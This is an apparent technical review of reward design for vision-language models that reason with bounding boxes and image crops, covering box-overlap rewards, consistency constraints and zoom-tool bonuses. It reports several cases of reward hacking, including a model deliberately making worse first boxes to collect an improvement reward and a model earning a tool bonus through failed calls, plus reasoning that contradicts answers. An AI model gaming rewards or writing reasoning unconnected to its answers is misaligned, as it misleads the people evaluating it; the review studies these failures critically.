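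Wang and colleagues gave six models the true evidence boxes as text on TreeBench, which raised accuracy by 2.5 to 6.9 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 37.0% to 43.7%, so written coordinates can change answers even in a model that nobody has trained to use them. When the researchers masked the evidence in the image, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 54.8% to 33.8%, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell only from 37.0% to 31.8%. Much of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's original score therefore did not depend on seeing the evidence.

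Neither test included TreeVGR, the model for which the answer matters most. Nor did the researchers train a version on wrong boxes, the control that undid the claims for HINT and SCR. The ablation shows that adding the box reward raised accuracy, but it can't show whether the boxes had to be right, or whether TreeVGR's answers depend on the boxes it writes. (A later audit looked at the sentences around the boxes, and the next section covers it.)

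### Matching boxes one to one

Dual IoU lets several predictions match the same evidence box. In *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that a model could draw five nearly identical boxes around one target and get credit for all five. Their model, PreciseDoc-Reasoner, answers questions about documents such as academic papers and posters. Its reward uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair predictions one to one with evidence boxes so that the total IoU is as high as possible. The score is the fraction of pairs whose IoU exceeds 0.5, minus a penalty of |N − M| / N for drawing the wrong number of boxes.

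*Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues, 2026) also matches boxes one to one. Its model, OP-HRG, locates parts of objects, such as the handle of a mug, and does not answer questions. The IoU reward is the sum of the matched pairs' IoUs divided by the larger of N and M.

The rules disagree considerably about the same boxes.

| What the model draws | TreeVGR | PreciseDoc-Reasoner | OP-HRG |
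|---|---|---|---|
| Both evidence boxes (IoU 0.8 and 0.6) and one stray | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| The same with ten more strays | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| One of two evidence boxes (0.8), nothing else | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Five copies of a box on a single target (0.8 each) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

TreeVGR's rule has two weaknesses in this example. Half the reward is recall, which stray boxes cannot reduce, so a model that has found both objects keeps a reward of at least 0.35 however many boxes it adds. The rule also gives a slightly higher reward for finding only the cart than for finding the cart and the bicycle with one stray box, although the cart alone is not enough to answer the question. PreciseDoc-Reasoner's penalty, as written, is instead too harsh, because it cancels all credit for a correct box if a second one is missing.

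One-to-one matching alone does not stop a model from enumerating boxes. When Lu and colleagues removed the penalty for the number of boxes, their model produced large numbers of similar boxes and very long responses, sometimes with no final answer. It scored 34.6% accuracy on BBox-DocVQA, a document benchmark, compared with 76.0% for the full version and 69.0% after the cold start. Its localisation score there rose from 51.2 to 72.0 because that score measures only recall. On a second benchmark, which also penalises surplus boxes, localisation fell from 46.4 to 10.5. TreeVGR's recall-only run had failed in the same way on photographs.

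### A threshold or a sliding scale

With an IoU threshold of 0.5, boxes with IoUs of 0.51 and 0.95 earn the same reward. If a group's four boxes have IoUs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, they all earn nothing, so the box term doesn't favor the best one. Mehrab and colleagues point out that loose thresholds let a prediction drift around the target without losing reward, while strict ones leave too few successful rollouts to learn from.

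Continuous IoU ranks those four boxes and, if their answers are equally good, gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, so boxes with IoUs of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86 receive the same four advantages. Differences this small may be smaller than the errors in the label, in which case the model is learning from noise. A threshold would give these four boxes the same reward.

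Continuous IoU is 0 for every box that misses the target completely, so it gives the model no guidance on how to get closer. *MedMO* (Deria, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a model for medical images by combining the distance between the coordinates with generalised IoU, which becomes more negative as two separate boxes move apart. A near miss therefore earns more than a distant one, which helps a model that is still learning to search. The reward for a miss can also be generous. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with a target 100 pixels square, a box of the same size that misses it by 10 pixels has an IoU of 0 but earns about 0.63 out of 1 under this formula. For a question about the colour of a cart, that box could be on the car parked next to it.

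### Weighting the answer and the evidence

TreeVGR gives the answer and the boxes equal weight. Lu and colleagues use

R = 0.8 R_acc + 0.2 R_IoU

to put more emphasis on the answer. If we score the four rollouts above with these weights and the 0.5 threshold, the correct answer with the misplaced box has an advantage of 0.73 instead of 0.16. Training would then reinforce it quite strongly. The weights stop mattering when every rollout in a group gives an equally good answer, because only the boxes differ and dividing by the standard deviation cancels their weight. They also did not save the run without a penalty for surplus boxes, which lost half its accuracy although the answer was worth four-fifths of the reward.

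Lu and colleagues report no runs with other weights or with the answer reward alone, so we can't attribute the rise from 69.0% to 76.0% to the box reward. Their comparison with other models suggests that a model can answer questions about documents correctly without producing accurate boxes. GPT-5.2 answered 91.9% of the same questions correctly with an average IoU of 2.2, compared with 51.2 for PreciseDoc-Reasoner. GPT-5.2 may be bad at writing coordinates for things it has read correctly, but in that case we can learn little from its coordinates about what it based its answers on.

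The evidence boxes for one question need not be equally important either. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding the Inner Eye*, trained a model called GRiP with a version of dual IoU that gives each evidence box a salience weight sₖ:

recall = Σₖ sₖ maxᵢ IoU(pᵢ, bₖ) / Σₖ sₖ

The weight is 1 for ordinary objects and higher for critical ones. Precision is unweighted, so every stray box carries the same penalty. If the cart has a weight of 2 and a nearby lamp post has a weight of 1, a model that finds only the cart, with an IoU of 0.8, has a recall of 0.53. If it finds only the lamp post, with the same IoU, its recall is 0.27. Unweighted recall would be 0.40 in both cases.

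GRiP scored 51.3% on TreeBench and TreeVGR scored 50.4%, a difference of about four questions. GRiP also had a second new reward, for reasoning that resembles one of three reference solutions, and Wei and colleagues did not test the two rewards separately, so there is no good evidence yet that salience weighting helps. GRiP's 91.9% on V* is even harder to interpret, because Wei and colleagues say they took difficult training samples from the V* benchmark. If those samples included test questions, the score is inflated.

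### The labels behind the reward

All these rewards assume that someone has marked the evidence correctly. For TreeBench, eight specialists worked through 1,000 images in three rounds of checking and produced 405 questions. That process is far too slow for creating training data, so Wang and colleagues reused datasets that already had boxes. Wei and colleagues used a more expensive method, in which experts assigned salience scores and refined three reference solutions for each of 37,000 samples.

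Lu and colleagues avoided manual labelling for part of their data by generating documents from LaTeX source code, with a command that records the position of each marked phrase as the page compiles. They chose this method because the coordinates from document-parsing software were not accurate enough. For their questions with reasoning, they used existing datasets, and they acknowledge that a small subset of those boxes is irrelevant to the question. Mehrab and colleagues had outlines of object parts but no boxes, so they drew a box around each connected piece of an outline. This saves work, but if a finger crosses the handle of a mug and splits its outline in two, the model must draw two boxes to earn full credit.

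Small labelling errors matter most for small objects. If the labelled box is 4 pixels too far to the right, a perfect prediction for an object 200 pixels square still gets an IoU of 0.96, but for an object 20 pixels square it gets 0.67. A label on the wrong object does more damage, because a rollout that finds the right object earns no box reward and one that repeats the annotator's mistake earns the full reward. Reich and Schultz showed how much bad labels could hide in the older models, but none of the groups in this section measured how often their training boxes were wrong. These problems are one reason other researchers have looked for rewards that need no boxes.

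### A reward for improvement that made the first box worse

OP-HRG first locates the whole object, then draws an initial box around the part, writes a short criticism of that box, and gives a final box. Mehrab and colleagues added a reward for improvement to make the criticism useful. In its simplest version, this reward was the final box's IoU minus the initial box's IoU, or zero if the box got no better.

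The first box's IoU rose for a while, then collapsed towards zero. Mehrab and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to make poor first attempts because correcting them earned a larger reward.

The rewards did nothing to prevent this. Suppose the first box has an IoU of a, the final box has a higher IoU of b, and the model earns both as rewards. Adding the improvement reward gives a total of a + b + (b − a) = 2b, which doesn't depend on the quality of the first box. With a final box of 0.7, the total is 1.4 whether the first box scored 0.7 or 0. If the first box earned no reward of its own, the total would be 2b − a, so a worse first box would increase it.

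To fix this, Mehrab and colleagues ran SAM3, a separate segmentation model, on every training query before training and recorded its IoU. Improvement was now the margin by which the final box's IoU exceeded that of the first box or SAM3's, whichever was higher. If SAM3 scores 0.6 and the final box 0.7, a first box that scores 0 now leads to a total reward of 0 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, while one that scores 0.7 still leads to 1.4. With this change, the first box stayed accurate throughout training.

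The protection depends on SAM3 producing a good box. If SAM3 finds nothing, its score is zero and the reward reverts to the original formula. The same happens once the model's first box is better than SAM3's, but then the model would have to give up a good first box to exploit the formula.

By the end of training, OP-HRG still wrote the criticism but almost always kept its first box. When Mehrab and colleagues asked the trained model for a single box without any criticism, the average overlap with the labelled parts was 75.4%, compared with 75.6% for the full procedure. They conclude that practice in revising improved the model during training, and that the written self-check contributed almost nothing to the boxes it produced afterwards.

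## Does reasoning with boxes follow from what the image shows?

A box reward scores the coordinates a model writes, and an outcome reward scores its final answer, but neither scores the sentences in between. TreeVGR could box the cart perfectly, write that the cart is red, answer "green", and still receive the maximum reward. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) measured how often TreeVGR and similar models contradict themselves like this, then trained a model to avoid it.

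### Scoring the sentences as well as the boxes

Kancheti and colleagues use three scores. Consistency is 1 if the reasoning supports the final answer and 0 if it does not. A language model assigns this score from the question, the reasoning and the answer, without the image. If the reasoning concludes that the green cart is red and the answer is "red", the response scores 1.

Semantic grounding is the share of visual claims in the reasoning that are true. A program splits the reasoning into sentences and drops those that describe nothing, such as "Let me look closer". A vision-language model then checks each remaining sentence against the image. If it finds two of three claims correct, the score is 0.67.

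Spatial grounding compares the boxes in the reasoning with labelled evidence regions. It uses the same one-to-one matching as OP-HRG and also divides by the larger of the two box counts, but it replaces ordinary IoU with complete IoU. Complete IoU subtracts penalties for the distance between two boxes' centres and for a difference in their proportions.

These scores are better at exposing unfaithful reasoning than at confirming faithful reasoning. In one example, a model argued for "lamp" and then answered "box", so the answer evidently didn't follow from the argument. If it had answered "lamp", we would have learned much less, because the model might have chosen that answer before it wrote any reasoning. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) warn that a model's internal features can produce an answer directly, with the reasoning added as a justification.

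### An audit of models that reason with coordinates

The audit used about 6,300 questions from seven spatial reasoning benchmarks, covering topics such as depth, relative position and navigation. The audited models included TreeVGR and ViGoRL-Spatial, which attaches image coordinates to every reasoning step. Kancheti and colleagues also trained a comparison model, GRPO-T, with rewards only for the answer and the format. All the models in the table started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and FGRPO is the version trained with the three new scores. The figures are percentages, and the inconsistency rate covers all responses, including those with wrong answers.

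| Model | Accuracy | Inconsistent responses | Correct visual claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answering directly | 64.2 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, asked to reason first | 59.7 | – | – |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | 62.3 | 16.2 | – |
| TreeVGR | 62.4 | 26.0 | 81.9 |
| GRPO-T | 65.2 | 26.1 | 72.7 |
| FGRPO | 67.2 | 1.7 | 86.0 |

Writing coordinates into the reasoning does not guarantee that the answer will agree with it. TreeVGR described the images more accurately than GRPO-T, but its answers contradicted its reasoning just as often. Its box reward may have improved the descriptions, although the two models also had different training data. ViGoRL-Spatial was more consistent, but the answer still contradicted the reasoning in about one in six of its responses.

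The first two rows suggest how a model can answer correctly even when its written reasoning is wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored more than four points lower when it had to reason before answering, so some answers were easier to get directly from the image. A model trained with a format reward that requires written reasoning might still get its answers directly from the image and produce the reasoning only to meet the format requirement.

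Over 1,000 training steps, GRPO-T's accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but its inconsistency rate also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%. The outcome reward may explain the increase in inconsistency. In one response, GRPO-T counted two giraffes in its reasoning but correctly answered that there were three. If this happened during training, the reward would reinforce the miscount along with the answer.

### Weights that rise while the model falls short

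The obvious remedy is to add the new scores to the reward, but then someone has to choose their weights. Faithful GRPO, or FGRPO, instead sets a minimum for the average of each score and adjusts the weights during training. It maximises the task reward (half for a correct answer, half for the format) subject to

E[Rₖ] ≥ τₖ

where Rₖ is one of the three scores and τₖ its threshold. The thresholds are 0.95 for consistency, 0.95 for semantic grounding and 0.7 for spatial grounding (an appendix gives 0.65 for the last of these).

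A standard way to handle such constraints is to turn them into terms of a single objective, called the Lagrangian:

L = E[R_task] + Σₖ λₖ (E[Rₖ] − τₖ)

Each λₖ is a weight, or multiplier. Training alternates between improving the model under the current weights and updating the weights themselves. The second step is dual ascent:

λₖ ← λₖ + 0.05 (τₖ − c̄ₖ)

Here c̄ₖ is the average score in the current batch, and λₖ must stay between 0 and 5. All weights start at 1. If 74% of the eligible responses in the first batch are consistent, the consistency weight becomes

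1 + 0.05 × (0.95 − 0.74) = 1.0105

After 100 batches like this, the weight would reach 2.05. If every response then became consistent, it would fall by only 0.0025 per batch and take 420 batches to return to 1. Because the threshold is so high, the pressure for consistency grows much faster than it fades.

The weights enter GRPO through the advantages. FGRPO compares the rollouts in a group separately on each score, then computes

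A = A_task + Σₖ λₖ Aₖ

Suppose all five rollouts for a question reach the correct answer, but one contradicts itself. Their task advantages are all zero. The consistency advantages are +0.5 for the four consistent rollouts and −2 for the other. A weight of 2 makes these +1 and −4 before a final rescaling.

A convincing benefit of separate normalisation is that it puts the scores on a common scale, so one that varies widely within a group cannot dominate the others. Kancheti and colleagues say that it stops a score from cancelling out when all rollouts in a group receive the same value, but subtracting the mean gives that score an advantage of zero under either method.

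Consistency and semantic grounding count only for responses with correct answers. Otherwise, the model could meet the thresholds by describing the image accurately and arguing coherently for wrong answers. Spatial grounding counts only for training questions that have labelled boxes, roughly 20,000 of the 49,000.

The thresholds that Kancheti and colleagues call hard constraints are softer than the name suggests. Each applies to a batch average, so individual responses can fall short. The weights are also capped, so a model can keep missing a threshold even after the weight reaches its maximum.

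### How much the constraints helped

The abstract of *Faithful GRPO* reports that FGRPO reduced the inconsistency rate from 24.5% to 1.7%, though the results and conclusion give 26.1% as the starting figure. The share of correct visual claims rose from 72.7% to 86.0%. Accuracy rose by two points over GRPO-T, and by about one point in a smaller model with 3 billion parameters.

More than half of the two-point gain came from one benchmark, MindCube, whose questions are about scenes shown in several images. FGRPO scored 49.3% on it and GRPO-T scored 41.7%. On two of the other six benchmarks, FGRPO scored slightly lower than GRPO-T. On three of the seven, it also scored lower than the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B did when answering directly.

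Several partial versions show which changes mattered. The figures are again percentages averaged over the seven benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Inconsistent responses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format rewards only (GRPO-T) | 65.2 | 26.1 |
| Consistency and box scores added to the reward | 65.0 | 4.2 |
| Consistency and box scores multiplied into the reward | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| FGRPO with the consistency constraint only | 66.2 | 0.5 |
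| FGRPO with fixed weights | 66.3 | 1.1 |
| Full FGRPO | 67.2 | 1.7 |

Simply adding the scores to the reward removed most of the contradictions and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The changing weights, the most elaborate part of the method, raised accuracy by 0.8 points over fixed weights but left slightly more contradictions. Rewarding consistency seems to matter much more than changing the weights.

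The contribution of the boxes is harder to judge. Adding both grounding constraints to the consistency-only version raised accuracy by one point, but no run separates the effect of the sentence constraint from that of the box constraint. Kancheti and colleagues also don't report box overlap on the seven benchmarks. FGRPO may have taught the model to draw better boxes, or to write more accurate sentences around boxes of the same quality.

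### Can the judges be trusted?

A model trained on a judge's scores can learn that judge's quirks. Kancheti and colleagues therefore used Qwen3-VL-30B as the judge during training and GPT-5.4 for the final evaluation, so the improvement cannot depend entirely on quirks specific to Qwen3-VL-30B.

But both judges apply the same definitions of consistency and grounding, and the paper includes only one set of instructions. Both could therefore give high scores to a habit that satisfies the definitions without improving the reasoning. One of the printed FGRPO responses may be an example. Its second sentence gives the count as at least three giraffes, and almost every sentence after that repeats the number until the final answer of "3.0". The response is consistent and its count is correct, but it contains very little reasoning.

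Repetition may also raise the grounding score. Under the printed instructions, the judge counts a true sentence as correct even if it elaborates on an earlier observation. A response with one true claim and one false one scores 50%, but adding three true elaborations of the first claim would raise the score to 80% without correcting the mistake. The judge is also supposed to skip sentences that add no new visual detail, which limits this effect. But in the paper's description of the reward, repeated claims count as incorrect, so it is unclear which rule applied during training.

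Human checks would help here. Kancheti and colleagues promise a comparison with human annotations, but they validate a different program, which checks final answers, by comparing it with GPT-5.

Uppaal and colleagues compared model judges with people, using reasoning about 300 questions on mathematics, science and ordinary photographs. Two people and several models identified the steps that described the image and decided whether each description was accurate. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when ratings match perfectly. The best judges scored 0.93 or 0.94 for identifying descriptions, but none scored above 0.69 for judging their accuracy. Asking the judge to describe the image first helped slightly, but also asking it to explain its decisions did not.

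GPT-5.4 is newer than any of those judges and may agree with people more often. Random mistakes are also unlikely to explain the 13-point improvement, since they would affect both models and tend to shrink the difference between them. A greater concern is that GPT-5.4 may systematically prefer FGRPO's style. The consistency result is more reliable, because comparing an argument with its conclusion is easier than checking it against an image, and small disagreements between judges could not explain a fall from 26.1% to 1.7%.

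### Misleading a model on purpose

None of these scores measures whether changing the reasoning changes the answer. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* by changing the reasoning of ViGoRL-Spatial and four other models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. They used four sets of questions about spatial relations and a broader vision benchmark that also includes counting.

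When ViGoRL-Spatial's reasoning was replaced with a short, uninformative remark and the model had to answer immediately, its accuracy rose on all five benchmarks, by between 1.0 and 5.2 points. The model was trained to tie each step of its reasoning to a place in the image, yet on average these steps, including their coordinates, were unnecessary for accuracy and may even have reduced it. The steps still had an effect, since the model was less certain of its answers without them. A similar total score can also hide changes to individual answers.

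In another test, Zhao and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a false statement that favoured a wrong option, then let the model continue. If the reasoning starts with "the cart is red", a model whose answer depends on its reasoning should often answer "red". Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker behaved much like this, and their probability for the correct option fell almost to zero. ViGoRL-Spatial was much better at keeping to the correct answer. False captions placed before the question also reduced accuracy across the models, but adding a doubt such as "but I could be wrong" recovered much of the loss.

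The models that best resisted the false statements also contradicted themselves most, even on ordinary questions. The consistency check fails a model that ignores a false start and answers correctly from the picture, but passes one that follows the false start to a wrong answer. Consistency between reasoning and answer is therefore a poor substitute for dependence on the image. Training for near-perfect consistency could make a model easier to mislead. Kancheti and colleagues do not report testing this on FGRPO, which would be a natural model to try.

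Zhao and colleagues also trained their own models and, as in GRPO-T, consistency tended to fall as accuracy rose. Adding true and false captions and opening statements to 40% of the spatial and counting questions made the model better at resisting false captions, but did not stop consistency from falling. A reward given only when the answer was correct and the reasoning supported it did preserve consistency. But when they combined this reward with the added captions and statements, the model learned to follow the helpful ones instead of checking them against the image.

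These results varied greatly with the random seed used in training, sometimes more than with the choice of training data. Kancheti and colleagues report only one score for each version of their model, so small differences, including the 0.8 points from changing weights, may not be reliable.

The problem may be less severe in larger commercial models. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and two versions of Google's Gemini were less swayed by the false text than the open models, and their reasoning agreed with their answers more often. They still made errors, and one reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit a false caption. Zhao and colleagues note that their faithfulness measure shows only whether a model's reasoning agrees with its answer, not how the model reached that answer.

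### Random boxes in VGR

Changing a box in the reasoning is a more direct test of whether the box matters. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2025), whose group overlaps with the one behind TreeVGR, tried this in *VGR*. Their model, VGR, first stores a detailed set of visual tokens for the whole image. When the model writes a box, a program copies the tokens from that region into the reasoning. The model learned to do this by imitating 158,000 examples, without reinforcement learning.

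They ran two versions of the test. In the first, they kept the coordinates the model had written but inserted tokens from a random region. In the second, they also randomised the coordinates. They report a substantial loss of accuracy in both versions, and a larger one in the second.

The printed scores can't be used to estimate that loss. On V*, VGR scored 67.7% undisturbed, and its listed scores in the two tests are 37.4% and 37.7%. But on MMStar, a general vision benchmark, the listed score is 72.6% with random tokens and 41.7% undisturbed, which would mean that random regions raised accuracy by 30.9 points. The same two rows appear elsewhere in *VGR* under different benchmark names, as results for versions trained on only 25,000 examples. They were probably copied into the random-box table by mistake, which leaves only the paper's written claim that accuracy dropped sharply.

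Even a genuine 30-point drop wouldn't establish how much VGR needs the correct tokens. It would show that the inserted tokens can change the answer, which a measure of overlap can't show. But random tokens can reduce accuracy even if the correct ones add little. Suppose the whole photograph is already enough for VGR to identify the cart as green. If a program then inserts tokens from a red awning in place of the cart's, the model may well answer "red". That error would add to the drop even though the model didn't need the cart's tokens to answer correctly.

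A model that receives no inserted tokens is a better comparison for that purpose. Wang, Kang and colleagues trained one, and it scored 39.7% on MMStar, two points below the full version. It also scored 1.5 points lower on questions about charts and 0.5 lower on questions about documents, but 0.8 higher on RealWorldQA, which uses everyday photographs. The inserted tokens seem to help a little on most of these benchmarks. They may matter more on V*, where the targets are small, but there is no V* score for this version.

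VGR was trained on examples whose boxes another model had checked against their labels. Random boxes are therefore unfamiliar as well as wrong, and some of the damage could come from their unfamiliarity alone. Researchers have run similar tests on models that zoom in on images by replacing the crops they receive.

### Does better grounding carry over to new data?

Grounded reasoning would be valuable even without strict faithfulness if it helped a model handle unfamiliar data. In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) claim to have found such a relationship, which they call a "behavioral law".

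Rahman and colleagues asked models to reason step by step about videos, walks through buildings and household tasks. Object detectors and other programs then measured the share of claims in each step that the images supported, called the step grounding rate. The researchers compared this rate with how well the models kept their performance on new objects, buildings and tasks. The correlation was 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

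Its 24 data points come from only eight models, each measured on three benchmarks. The larger difficulty is that the models rank in the same order for accuracy and grounding on every benchmark. On the video questions, the correlation between the two, calculated from the published scores, is 0.99. Stronger models may simply be better at describing images, answering questions and handling new data.

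Rahman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.68 after controlling for accuracy, and 0.78 among the five models with about 7 billion parameters. Among those five, LLaVA-1.6 had the best grounding and was also the most accurate. With so few models, and with grounding and accuracy varying almost together, it is very hard to estimate the effect of grounding separately from that of accuracy.

The comparison also involved no change to any model's training. Even if grounding predicts performance on unfamiliar data, a reward that raises the grounding score may not improve that performance, particularly if the model can earn the reward by repeating safe descriptions. Testing this would require training the same model with and without the reward, over several random seeds, and evaluating each version on new data.

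## How is a model rewarded for zooming into the right region?

TreeVGR writes down the cart's location but doesn't zoom in on it. A model that zooms in can be rewarded based on what the crop shows, without anyone having to label a box. The first rewards for zooming gave the model extra credit for requesting any crop, regardless of what it showed.

### The zooming loop

A zooming model writes some reasoning, then either answers or requests a crop of the image. If it requests a crop, it receives the crop and continues writing. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) allowed up to six rounds of this.

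During training, the whole exchange counts as one rollout. The loss excludes the crop's visual tokens because the model did not generate them. GRPO applies the rollout's advantage to the reasoning and the coordinates, without using labels for the correct region.

Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way without a cold start. In early attempts, the model was reluctant to zoom and often chose a poor region when it did. They therefore selected the training questions more carefully. They dropped those that the starting model always or never got right, and among questions about small details they kept only those that a close look at the true region could solve. They also added a bonus to the reward:

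R = R_acc + R_format + 1[correct] · R_tool

R_tool is a bonus for zooming at least once, and the factor in front of it is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The table shows percentage accuracy for models trained with and without this bonus, and for a model that Zheng and colleagues trained on the same data to reason only in text.

| Training | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
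| Zoom tool, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Zoom tool, bonus for any zoom | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Zoom tool, bonus only with a correct answer (DeepEyes) | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| Text-only reasoning | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |

Without the bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. It should then have performed much like the text-only model, but on HR-Bench 4K it scored 22 points lower, below even the untrained model's 68.8%. Zheng and colleagues do not explain this, so the bonus may have helped less than the first row suggests. DeepEyes scored 1.6 points higher than the text-only model on V*, the same on the 4K test and 11.8 points higher on the 8K test. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reports a replication in which taking the tool away from the trained model lowered its 8K score by only one point, so even the 8K gain may depend on the details of training.

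The model got better at locating targets during training, even though the reward did not include box overlap. Its average IoU on V* was low for the first 20 steps, rose as the model zoomed more often, and stayed high after step 45 while the model zoomed less. An outcome reward can improve localization if rollouts that find the target more often end in a correct answer.

### A bonus that fades

*Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why models stop zooming. A model that is new to the zoom tool uses it badly, so rollouts that zoom earn less reward than rollouts that reason in text. Many training questions also don't need a closer look. The model therefore abandons the tool before learning to use it, which the paper calls a "learning trap".

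Su and colleagues began with a cold start of 7,500 examples, 5,500 of which used a visual operation, such as zooming into an image or selecting a frame from a video. They built each example from a template around a known evidence region, because GPT-4o, when writing freely, sometimes zoomed into the wrong place and still answered correctly. Some examples deliberately include a wrong crop before the right one, so that the model learns to recover from mistakes.

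The reward for a rollout is then

R = r + α · max(H − z, 0) · 1[zoomed] + β · min(N − n, 0)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The middle term is the "curiosity" bonus. It depends on z, the share of rollouts for this question that use a visual operation, and on a target share H. The last term is a penalty for using more than N operations, where n is the number the rollout used.

Suppose H is 0.3 and only one of eight rollouts zooms. Then z is 0.125, and that rollout earns a bonus of 0.175α, even if its answer is wrong. Once three of the eight zoom, z is 0.375, which exceeds H, so the bonus disappears. Su and colleagues designed the bonus to shrink as more rollouts zoom so that the model could not keep earning it regardless of the answer.

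Without the bonus, the share of rollouts that used a visual operation fell from about 55% to zero within 240 training steps. With the bonus, the share fell at first, levelled off, and began to climb after about 200 steps, eventually reaching about 80%. The resulting model, Pixel-Reasoner, scored 84.3% on V*, compared with 81.1% without the bonus.

Su and colleagues also found a model exploiting the bonus. When they left the self-correction examples out of the cold start, a growing share of the model's tool calls returned errors, yet it could still reach the correct answer. It received the bonus for trying to zoom and the answer reward for reasoning that ignored the result. They call this reward hacking, and report that the full cold start kept the rate of failed calls low. But a low error rate only shows that the program could execute the calls. A crop of the awning causes no error, and DeepEyes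 and Pixel-Reasoner both give it the same reward as a crop of the cart.

### What the crops contained

Hou and colleagues checked the crops that the two models made on V*. They gave GPT-4o the question and one crop at a time, without the model's reasoning, and asked whether the crop clearly showed anything the question mentioned. They counted a response as faithful if any of its crops passed. By this measure, 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's were faithful.

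The any-crop rule is lenient. If the question is whether the cart stands to the left of the bicycle, a crop of the cart alone passes, although it isn't enough to answer the question. A response with one good crop and four useless ones also passes, and a crop of nearly the whole photograph may pass too.

In another respect, the check may be too strict for DeepEyes. Liu and colleagues found that DeepEyes's crops on V* cover 0.7% of the picture on average. If such a crop shows a patch of green paint, GPT-4o may not recognise a cart in it, but DeepEyes also has the full photograph and may use it to identify the cart. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 57%.

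### Scoring every crop

Hou and colleagues' own model, CodeV, writes short Python programs to crop or rotate the image instead of calling a fixed zoom tool. After a cold start on 333,000 examples, they trained it with a method they call tool-aware policy optimization, or TAPO. Its reward is

R = λ_acc · r_acc + λ_tool · r_tool

where r_acc scores the answer and r_tool is the average score of the rollout's tool calls. The weight on the tool score is smaller than the weight on the answer.

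A judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scores each crop. It is given only the question and the crop, not the code or the reasoning. Hou and colleagues had also tried judging the code and the reasoning, but this was expensive and unreliable. Hiding them also prevents the model being trained from raising its score with a persuasive description of a bad crop. According to the printed instructions, a crop scores 1 if it clearly shows at least one object from the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match.

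The average makes this reward stricter than the any-crop rule. A rollout that crops the cart once scores 1, but if it also crops the awning, its score falls to (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625.

Suppose, for example, that the answer has a weight of 1 and the tool score a weight of 0.5. (Hou and colleagues don't give the actual weights.) TAPO subtracts the group's mean reward to get the advantage but, unlike ordinary GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

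| Answer | Crop | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | cart | 1.500 | +0.69 |
| right | awning | 1.125 | +0.31 |
| wrong | cart | 0.500 | −0.31 |
| wrong | awning | 0.125 | −0.69 |

Training still reinforces the rollout that cropped the awning and answered correctly, though less than half as strongly as the one that cropped the cart. As with TreeVGR's box reward, we cannot tell from the sum whether the correct answer in the first row came from the crop.

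Giving a useless crop 0.25 is a strange choice. A rollout with no crop has no tool score to average, and if the program counts the missing score as zero, the model gets a higher reward for cropping the awning than for not cropping. That would be a small version of the bonus that Hou and colleagues blame for the earlier models' behaviour.

### Keeping the crops small

Hou and colleagues rely on two safeguards against crops that cover nearly the whole photograph. The cold-start data contains few oversized crops, so the model already tends to make small ones when reinforcement learning begins. They also say the judge checks whether the target is the main content of the crop, which should lower the score of a very large or cluttered one.

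However, the judge's printed instructions don't include crop size as a criterion, only whether the crop clearly shows an object from the question. The judge may still mark down a large crop in which the target is hard to see, but this depends on its visual ability.

They also gave negative scores for obvious misuse, such as invalid coordinates, repeated crops that change nothing, or code that only reads and saves the image. For questions that need no visual search, they gave tool calls a reward close to zero to avoid encouraging the model to crop an image it can already read.

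### What the tool score contributed

The table shows the percentage accuracy of several versions of CodeV. The last two columns give Hou and colleagues' averages, one over their perception benchmarks and the other over their mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | V* | Perception | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 75.0 | 62.8 | 49.7 |
| Cold start only | 76.4 | 61.7 | 47.7 |
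| Reinforcement learning, no cold start | 78.5 | 67.0 | 52.9 |
| Cold start, then answer reward only | 82.7 | 67.5 | 51.2 |
| The same plus a consistency reward | 83.2 | 67.6 | 50.4 |
| Tool score from GPT-5-nano | 84.3 | 68.7 | 52.4 |
| Tool score from Qwen2.5-VL-32B (CodeV) | 84.8 | 69.7 | 54.2 |

Without a cold start, the model fell back on reasoning in text, as Su and colleagues had found. It eventually did the same with the answer reward alone. Adding the tool score raised accuracy on V* by 2.1 points, or about four of its 191 questions.

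The three-point gain on reasoning benchmarks is harder to attribute to better crops, because tool calls earn almost nothing on questions without visual search. On the MathVision-Mini math problems, the version with GPT-5-nano judging crops scored 23.7% and the version with Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 33.6%. Crops hardly matter on this test, so the ten-point difference suggests that scores vary a good deal between training runs.

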